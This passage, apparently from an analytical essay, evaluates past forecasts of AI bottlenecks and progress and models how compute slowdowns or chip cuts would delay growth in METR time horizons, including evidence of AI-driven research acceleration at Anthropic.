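Small errors don't explain all the failures, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed within 50 with twelve, which fits Zhao's finding that the same steps become harder in a longer task. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that models had seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

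*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote, replied to Apple within days. Lawsen pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people had no solution, because the boat was too small, yet Apple had counted them as failures. Apple's team withdrew those cases. Lawsen also blamed limits on the length of the models' output, but this was less convincing because the collapse came well before the models reached those limits. On the eight-disk puzzle, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

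Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues objected that using a tool reveals nothing about reasoning, much as a teacher learns nothing about a student's understanding of calculus if the student uses software on the exam. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to study reasoning, but someone planning for what AI systems will be able to do has to count what they can do with tools.

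Five months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a program that worked out the moves. They gave each move to a fresh call to a model, which saw only what it needed for that move. They then repeated the question until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is correct with probability *p*, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the vote goes wrong with probability

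$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}}$$

If a model gets 1% of moves wrong, requiring a four-vote lead reduces the error rate to about one in 96 million, which gives a 99% chance of a million correct moves in a row. Without voting, the chance is practically zero. The method works because the model tends to make different mistakes on separate attempts. Someone must also divide the task into small steps beforehand, which is easy for this puzzle and hard for most real work.

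Apple's measurements are good evidence about the models of early 2025 if the unsolvable puzzles are excluded. The broader claim about fundamental barriers came with no date and no later test. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle was weak evidence for such a barrier because it depends so heavily on the error rate.

### The reaction to GPT-5

Many people found GPT-5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and some took it as a sign that progress was stalling. They were comparing it with recent models as well as with GPT-4. METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, against 1 hour and 32 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. That increase amounts to a doubling about every 197 days, almost the same as METR's long-run trend at the time of a doubling every 207 days.

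tdko, a forum user, made a skeptical claim specific enough to score, comparing GPT-5 with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI progress accelerates rapidly. On the scenario's fastest curve, the 80% time horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and tdko could not see how any model that year would have a horizon eight times as long. That was almost certainly right, since even the longest 50% horizon was only about five hours in early 2026. Progress was slower than this extremely fast forecast, but it did not fall below its previous trend, and it then sped up.

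### What the critics can still claim

Several criticisms have survived the benchmark results, including that models do not learn on the job. A new employee improves with experience, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so anything it learns at work has to go into notes or the text it is processing. LeCun's slides listed persistent memory among the missing pieces. The criticism is plausible, but critics rarely say how to measure it. They could do so by giving an AI agent and a newly hired person the same unfamiliar job for three months and predicting how much each one's error rate will fall.

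LeCun put numbers on the claim that people need less data than language models to learn. He calculated that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through a model's training text, and noted that a teenager can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. But he also estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data as the model, mostly through the eyes, so whether people need less data depends on what counts as data. To be scored, a claim of this kind should specify the skill, the amount of practice, the earlier experience allowed, and the date. Even a correct claim would not show that progress must slow, because developers have so far found ways to supply more data.

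The evidence is mixed on the claim that skills transfer poorly between tasks. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, but METR found that agents struggled in messy settings where feedback was unclear or they had to search for information. A testable version of the claim would predict that, over the next year, time horizons on checkable software tasks will double at least twice, while experts' ratings of the same developers' models on a specified type of judgment-heavy work will barely change.

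The reliability criticism is the easiest of these to score because METR publishes time horizons at more than one success rate. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon, a gap of two and a half doublings. In METR's 2025 data, both horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so reliability lagged but kept improving. At the 2025 rate, a model would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 17 months after reaching 50%. At the 2026 rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the lag would be about nine months.

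Many jobs need a success rate far above 80%. METR has too few tasks to measure even 95% with confidence, so estimates for 99% depend on the assumed shape of the success curve. If the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A curve fitted to GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons makes it about 280 times shorter. If GPT-6 Astra completes week-long tasks half the time, it would therefore complete tasks of about 8 to 35 minutes 99% of the time. At the current pace, 99% success on week-long tasks would follow in roughly two to two and a half years.

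## Adding up the record and correcting for its biases

The table below has one row for each of the main forecasts and claims scored so far. Its input column includes methods because the critics of algorithms claimed that a method would stop yielding gains. "Unscoreable" means no outcome could have settled the claim, usually because it lacked a date or a measure.

| Forecast | Input | Predicted date | Verdict on the input | Verdict on AI ability |
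|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Money for training compute | 2028 at the latest | Hit, but an easy one | No claim |
| Garfinkel, 2018 | Growth in training compute | "Pretty soon" | Unscoreable | Unscoreable |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2021 | Compute for image recognition | 2025 | Unscoreable | Unscoreable |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Growth in training compute | January 2025 | Hit | Miss, fairly narrow |
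| Marcus, 2022 | Gains from scale | Perhaps already | Unscoreable | Miss on reasoning |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | High-quality text | Before 2026 | Miss | Unscoreable |
| LeCun, 2024 | Writing one token at a time | Next few years | Miss | Miss |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | All public text | 2026 to 2032 | Open | Open |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Power, then chips | 2030 | Open, order wrong so far | No claim |
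| Press reports, November 2024 | Gains from pretraining | Already | Hit | Miss |
| Sutskever, 2024 | Human text | Already | Partial hit | No claim |
| Musk, 2025 | Human text | Already | Miss | No claim |
| Shojaee and colleagues, 2025 | Reasoning methods | None | Unscoreable | Unscoreable |
| Nesov, 2026 | Compute for the largest runs | After 2029 | Open | No claim |

Of the seven claims about inputs that can be settled, three were hits, one was a partial hit and three were misses. Only four of the claims about ability can be settled, and all four were misses.

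Four is a very small sample, and most of the four are not proper forecasts. Marcus and the newspapers were describing trouble that they thought had already begun, and LeCun gave no firm date. Only Lohn and Musser made both a dated forecast about an input and a claim about ability that can be scored. The shortages of packaging, power and memory fit the same pattern, since all three were real and the best models kept improving through them. But nobody in the table had predicted that any of them would slow AI by a particular date.

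### Why shortages did not become slowdowns

According to Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?*, the economist Julian Simon argued that people respond to a price spike by consuming less, searching for new supplies, finding substitutes and recycling. AI developers and their suppliers have done all four. They found methods that need less compute, built more packaging lines, generated training text, and trained on the same text several times.

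Substitution explains most of the gap between the two verdict columns. An analyst can forecast a shortage from estimates of supply and demand for one input, but forecasting its effect on ability also requires knowing every other way to reach the same ability, including ways nobody has invented yet. Lohn and Musser listed several alternatives but missed extra inference compute.

Shortages also drew in the money to relieve them. Buyers paid higher prices and suppliers expanded, as TSMC did with packaging. A forecaster could therefore be right that a component would run short but wrong about what would follow.

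The 2022 text forecast failed for a third reason. It defined the stock of text too narrowly. Correcting the definition made the stock thirty times larger but moved the projected date by less than four years, so the narrow definition explains the missed date better than it explains why progress continued.

The substitutes for text use more computing power, so they would help much less if the next shortage is of chips or money.

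### The forecasts of fast progress

*AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI progress accelerates rapidly, contains enough numbers and dates to be graded the same way. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, was the first to grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at an annual rate of about $20 billion.

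The AI Futures Project arrived at 65% by giving each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned compute, where growth was mostly on schedule.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They no longer included the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, so the two grades are not comparable and the improvement may partly reflect that change. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's finding that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate and calculated that AI's own contribution had sped up progress 1.7-fold. That would put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three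 months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given that outcome a chance below 4%.

The scenario's main prediction, that AI will take over AI research and rapidly become superhuman during 2027, is still open. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, and adds another bottleneck argument, that superhuman ability in other fields may have to wait for data from those fields. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch had relied partly on research bottlenecks when they predicted that superhuman AI programmers would arrive later than in the scenario. A year later, they described many of the scenario's specific predictions as "scarily close" to reality.

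A survey offers a broader test than one scenario. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the year, and Epoch AI helped analyze the 421 participants' answers.

| Measure | Start of 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
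| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were not a representative sample. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even so, four of the five benchmark results matched or beat their median forecast. They also underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion. Participants who expected human-level machines after 2030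 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected them sooner.

Other groups' forecasts were further off, and usually too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts had expected somewhat slower progress, and the heads of AI companies slightly faster. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those in September 2026.

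By the standard used for the bottleneck forecasts, *AI 2027* earns a partial hit on ability so far, because progress went in the predicted direction, but somewhat more slowly. The survey did slightly better. But forecasts of fast progress have also failed badly. Greg Brockman's 2018 forecast that the compute trend would last five more years was too high by a factor of about 4,000. Forecasters who were right about technology were also often wrong about other things. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by one of the writers of *AI 2027*, and found that its technical forecasts held up but its political and cultural ones mostly did not.

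### Which forecasts get into the record

People tend to remember forecasts that were bold or that failed in an entertaining way. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the predictions in a widely used collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people questioned by one interviewer in 2011 and 2012. Forecasts can also become distorted as they become famous. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The bottleneck forecasts have also been distorted, though less severely. Marcus's title was much firmer than his text, and people who cite the 2022 data forecast rarely repeat its "might".

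Two scorecards suggest that the hit rate can depend heavily on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions and counts one hit in five settled cases. Its misses include Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists every prediction made in this annual industry review since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% were full hits. The comparison is rough because five cases are very few and State of AI Report grades its own predictions, sometimes generously. For example, it predicted the first model with 10 trillion parameters and counted a hit when Microsoft had only demonstrated that it could train models of that size.

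The table of bottleneck forecasts has the same weakness. It contains claims that people argued about, and is unlikely to include an obscure engineer who correctly predicted that some technique would stop improving results. So it probably makes bottleneck forecasters look less accurate than they are.

Unsettled forecasts bias the table in the same direction. The State of AI Report rightly leaves open predictions out of its hit rates, since a forecast for 2030 can't be a miss in 2026. But forecasts of early trouble come due first, so the early results come mostly from the most pessimistic forecasts. The more moderate forecast, that growth in computing power will slow around 2029, can't be judged yet. The optimists' record has the same gap. A forum post, *Situational Awareness* (2026), graded eight predictions from the 2024 essay of that name, which forecast human-level AI by 2027. It rated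 three on track, one clearly wrong and four too early to judge.

### What five cases can show

AI progress has come through five scares since 2018, over the cost of compute, the supply of text, the supply of chips, the supply of electricity, and the gains from pretraining. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for judging what such a run of cases implies. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and nothing else is known, the chance that it happens next time is

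$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

After five scares with no slowdown, Laplace's rule gives a 1/7 chance, or 14%, that the next one will bring a slowdown, and a one in three chance that at least one of the next three will. These estimates are very uncertain. Under the same assumptions, a 90% range for the underlying rate runs from about 1% to 39%. The chance for the next scare would fall to 5% only after 18 scares in total without a slowdown.

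Even 14% is probably too low, because the rule assumes independent trials. Investors were willing to spend more on AI in almost every year since 2018, and their money paid for the extra packaging lines, the private generators and the computing power behind reinforcement learning. If the spending boom explains why most of the five scares didn't end in a stall, they may count as only about two independent cases, and the rule then gives 25%. The boom also helped the forecasts of fast progress come true, so treating the optimists' successes as separate evidence from the pessimists' failures largely counts the same evidence twice.

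One could also dispute the count of zero, because the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose slowly in the fifteen months to June 2024, while chips were scarce. Counting that as a real slowdown makes the record one in five and the estimate 29%.

These figures are a starting point for someone who knows nothing about the next bottleneck. Laplace applied the rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, and noted that anyone who understands the motion of the planets can answer on far better grounds. A planner who knows that the leading developers cannot keep taking a larger share of the world's chips should likewise give that limit a probability above 14%. The burden of proof is still on whoever predicts a break in the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of a 2022 tournament on existential risks, found that individual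 forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended current trends. This was partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

### The bet on metal prices

Simon is known largely for a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust the planet's resources. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues picked five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and staked $200 on each. If the inflation-adjusted price of the basket was higher in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would. All five metals got cheaper, and Ehrlich mailed a check for $576.07. People have cited the result ever since as proof that people can overcome scarcity through ingenuity.

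Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of these 98 bets, with an average return of 10.5%. He would also have won 59% of 25-year bets. The decade of the actual bet was one of the fifteen worst for him. But the ten-year periods overlap heavily, and 108 years contain only ten separate decades, so this result also rests on fewer independent cases than it seems to.

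The winner also depends on how prices are measured. Human Progress priced the metals in hours of blue-collar work instead of inflation-adjusted dollars and extended the data to 2019. Simon then wins 54.2% of the decades, or 69.9% excluding the years when the United States was at war, which were left out because the original contract had a war clause.

The larger argument was about whether scarcity would hold the world back, and neither count settles it. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) found an even split when it scored each metal separately. It also found that prices had barely changed over more than a century, while annual output grew fortyfold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. So Ehrlich could have won many of the bets on price and still have been wrong about the consequences, much as Lohn and Musser were right about compute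 but wrong about AI's abilities.

The outcome of a bet on AI progress would also have depended on its dates. Someone who bet in March 2023 that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by less than ten points in fifteen months would have won easily, but the same bet placed in August 2025 would have lost within ten months.

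## Estimating how much time the next bottleneck would buy

A planner who gives the next bottleneck a one in four chance of slowing AI still needs to know how long it would delay the abilities that matter. Suppose a slowdown begins in year *S* and makes progress *k* times slower. An ability that would otherwise have arrived in a later year *T* then arrives late by

$$(T-S)(k-1)\ \text{years}$$

If progress drops to half its speed in 2029, an ability due in 2031 arrives in 2033, while one due in 2028 still arrives on time. To use the formula, a forecaster has to estimate when compute growth will slow and how much that will slow progress.

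### Longer waits for bigger data centers

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would probably slow soon because each expansion takes longer to build than the last. A developer can rent up to about $30 million of computing power almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and a $10 to 30 billion site takes two to three, partly because it may need its own power plant. A $300 billion investment would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Lead time grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute.

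Long lead times matter because investors don't know what a much larger cluster will earn. Epoch AI expected them to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait to see how much money the resulting models made, and only then pay for the next. An expansion that takes longer to build therefore delays the decision about the next one.

OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

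A trillion dollars is less than two tenfold steps from $15 billion, so adding the extra lead time once would delay the cluster only until about 2032. Epoch AI's delay is longer because it accumulates, with each round of growth taking longer than the one before. If growth would take *n* years at the old pace, and each part of it is stretched by the lead time added so far, the total is roughly

$$n + \frac{n^2 \log_{10} 2.2}{2} = 5.3 + 4.9 \approx 10\ \text{years}$$

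The result depends heavily on the assumption about lead times. Epoch AI thought it plausible that they would lengthen by only four months per tenfold increase, in which case the same calculation gives a delay of about a year and a half.

So far the slowdown has not appeared in the leading developers' spending. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. OpenAI was spending roughly $13 billion a year in mid-2025. At the old pace, that would have grown to about $29 billion by mid-2026, but OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Construction has also gone faster than expected. Meta's Hyperion site was an example of a long lead time in the 2025 argument, with completion expected in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's newer list has it running in January 2028.

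One year is a short test of a forecast that runs to 2035 and puts the largest delays in later years. Developers can also avoid the wait by renting data centers that others have already built, as Anthropic did with xAI's. Renting helps one company but doesn't add to the world's supply, so lead times could still hold back the industry as a whole. But the forecast was for OpenAI's own compute, and it has been wrong so far. Using threefold growth instead of 2.2-fold in the calculation above puts the trillion-dollar cluster in late 2032, even with the longer lead times.

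### From slower compute to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown in compute would do to METR's time horizons. Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(A \times C), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

*Y* is the 50% time horizon, *C* is training compute, and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. In the second equation, more experiments make methods improve faster, to a degree set by *λ*, and a larger *β* means that each further gain is harder to find.

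Because good ideas get harder to find, a fixed number of chips would produce slower and slower gains in efficiency. Efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing, and the model settles into a state where efficiency grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as experiment compute. A slowdown in compute therefore hurts twice, since it holds back the size of training runs and also the discovery of better methods. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute, then

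$$\text{growth of } Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth of research compute}$$

where *γ* measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute when methods stay the same. Both time horizons and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that *γ* was constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. A seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

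Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. They estimated *γ* at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. The relationship was nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale but flattened slightly for the largest models. They called the evidence limited because it came from only two families.

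They estimated future compute using OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, reported by The Information. They assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterward and that chips would keep getting cheaper as fast as before. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. An AI with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, one-month tasks arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

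The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone would come later even without a slowdown, so more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period. The flattening could lengthen the delays further. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the projected date of a one-week horizon slipped by seven years instead of two.

These delays assume that there is no software feedback loop, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. In their second equation, only experiment compute improves the methods, so adding AI researchers would have no effect. They also tried a version that includes human researchers but not AI ones. The number of human researchers at OpenAI had grown 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

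### The same calculation from late 2026

Progress in 2026 no longer fits the proportional relationship, or at least the constant has changed. In the OpenAI data that Whitfill and colleagues used, compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, a bit more than threefold a year. Horizons now double every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, so under the model, research compute should also be growing about tenfold a year. Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year. Even if compute per dollar doubles every two years, its computing power would be growing less than sixfold a year.

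Some of the acceleration may come from the choice of tasks METR tests. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that found a similar doubling time, notes that developers put disproportionate effort into coding. But progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure, has sped up too.

On the faster trend, a slowdown would delay the milestones much less, because more of the progress towards them would happen before it began. The table below starts from a 50% horizon of one working week in November 2026. It assumes that compute growth falls from fourfold a year to 1.7-fold at the start of 2029, as Nesov's estimates for the largest training runs suggest, and that progress slows in proportion, which makes *k* about 2.6.

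| 50% time horizon | Date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay | Date if they double every 7 months | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | Mid-2027 | None | Early 2028 | None |
| One working year | Mid-2028 | None | Early 2030 | Almost 2 years |
| Ten working years | Mid-2029 | 11 months | Early 2032 | 5 years |

At the current pace, AI systems would succeed at half of year-long software tasks before the slowdown began, so a plan that needs extra time before that point would get none. Even on the older, slower trend, they would reach the one-month milestone without delay, whereas Whitfill and colleagues had expected it to slip by four years.

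The dates for long horizons are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. METR has warned that a horizon of months or years is hard to interpret, because its test tasks are self-contained and most projects of that length involve working with other people. It also found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Abilities that lag behind would reach each milestone later, so the same slowdown would delay them more. A planner therefore has to do the calculation separately for each dangerous ability.

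### What a tenfold cut in compute would do

A shortage slows the growth of compute but leaves developers with the chips they have. Governments or companies that wanted to slow AI could go further and take chips out of use. The AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI research from the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that progress would be about six times slower (80% interval: 3.5 to 8) if a developer lost nine-tenths of the compute it uses for experiments, AI researchers and training runs.

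If a developer with compute and staff frozen at their current level would take one year to make a step in ability, the same step would take about six years with a tenth of the chips. The delay would be even longer compared with a developer whose compute is still growing.

Progress would slow tenfold at first, then recover part of its speed. The developer would still have the model it had already trained and would keep finding better methods, which would make each remaining chip more productive. The research would also slow less than tenfold, because it depends on people and ideas as well as on experiments.

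A different shortcut gives a slowdown factor of two or less. Some models of AI progress multiply algorithmic efficiency by all the compute a developer has ever used for training. A cut in chips barely changes that total, so in these models progress continues at roughly the pace at which methods improve. If better methods account for most progress, the cut slows it by about half at most. This calculation is wrong because a new method doesn't improve training runs that finished years ago. To benefit from the method, the developer has to train with it, and now has only a tenth as much compute to do so.

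With some approximation, the slowdown settles at a factor of

$$N = 10^{\frac{\lambda+\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

with *λ* and *β* playing the same roles as before. If ideas never got harder to find (*β* = 0) and *λ* were 0.55, progress would be only about 3.5 times slower. If *β* were extremely large, better methods could barely help and the factor would approach ten. With *λ* = 0.55 and *β* = 1, which are illustrative values, the factor is 6.

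Nobody has measured these quantities well. The estimate of how strongly software progress depends on experiment compute came from polling AI researchers, and most of the wide interval comes from uncertainty about the current pace of software progress. The simulation may also understate the slowdown because it treats progress as one continuous training run. Some advances require training a new model from scratch, which is much harder with a tenth of the chips.

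### Whether AI labor can replace experiments

The proportional model and the tenfold cut both give long delays because in both, research depends heavily on experiments. If AI systems could do the same research with fewer experiments, a chip shortage would delay progress much less. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more hardware.

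Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, written *σ*. If compute *K* and research labor *L* matter equally at the start, the amount of effective research is

$$R = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Compute and labor are *complements* when *σ* is below 1, meaning each is of limited use without more of the other, and *substitutes* when *σ* is above 1. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The table shows how much research speeds up if AI multiplies labor while compute stays fixed.

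| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 1 | 3.2 times faster | 10 times faster | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times faster | 30 times faster | No limit |

At 0.5, a chip shortage would hold back even a vast workforce of AI researchers, and at 2 they could largely work around it.

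Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula. Labor and compute came out as substitutes in one and complements in the other, so the data did not settle the question, partly because both inputs grew together in those years, which makes it hard to separate their effects. It is also unclear what counts as an experiment. AI researchers can learn a lot from the chips they have if small tests reveal which methods will work in large models, but not if only tests near the size of the largest models are informative.

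Low values of *σ* also imply that extra compute would help surprisingly little. At 0.5, today's researchers could at most double their pace, even with unlimited extra compute. Yet experiment compute has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and few people in the field think most of it was wasted. The formula may not hold over such a wide range, because labor and compute may substitute for each other easily at some scales and hardly at all at others.

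A feedback loop can fade even if *σ* is 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated that doubling all the inputs to AI research yields a little less than one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. If compute supplies two-thirds of the effect and stays fixed, doubling labor yields about a third of a doubling. Better algorithms would let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, but each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. Ho and Whitfill proposed testing this with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their results.

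### What happened at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal Anthropic data that outsiders rarely see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

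METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

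Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their actual ability, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or its newer models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the figure for all developers understates the acceleration.

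Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check the finding that matters most to anyone counting on a bottleneck.

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labor by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that part of all progress comes from training compute, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total pace. With *σ* at 1 and equal weights on labor and compute, that requires four to nine times the labor. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's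 staff informally reported about twelve times. If *σ* were 0.5, no amount of AI labor could make methods improve three times as fast without extra compute.

But Anthropic did have extra compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. METR's finding about *training* compute does not rule this out. In Tadepalli's model, software progress depends on labor to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. A threefold speed-up then takes more than seven times the labor if research compute stays on its old path, but only three times if research compute also triples. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, and concludes that limits on research compute would work better than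 METR's figure suggests.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. A company's report on itself is weaker evidence than an outside review, but if progress sped up at Anthropic and not significantly at Google DeepMind, that would fit METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together.

These disagreements affect estimates of how long a shortage would delay progress. Suppose Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old pace, and a shortage returns its research compute to its old growth rate. If AI supplies 80% of the acceleration, progress would continue at about 1.8 times the old pace or more. On Tadepalli's account, it could fall below 1.5 times. In either case, Anthropic would still progress faster than the trend Whitfill and colleagues used to calculate their seven-year delay. A deeper shortage would also reduce what the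 AI researchers could contribute, by an amount that depends on *σ*.

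## Testing a plan for a slowdown it does not mention

People who write safety plans rarely state that the plans depend on AI progress slowing down. More often, the assumption is implicit in the timetable. For example, a safeguard may take three years to build, and the plan works only if nothing dangerous arrives before then. A reader can find the assumption in five steps.

1. Write down the lead time of each safeguard, including everything that has to exist before it works.
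2. State the AI ability that the safeguard must precede.
3. Estimate when that ability arrives if the current trend continues.
4. Compare the two dates.
5. Ask what happens if the slowdown never comes, comes late, slows safety work as much as it slows AI, or ends in a jump.

For abilities that track METR's time horizons, the third step is one line of arithmetic. If the longest horizon is now *h*, the dangerous ability needs a horizon of *H*, and horizons double every *d* months, the ability arrives after

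$$T = d \log_2 \frac{H}{h}\ \text{months}$$

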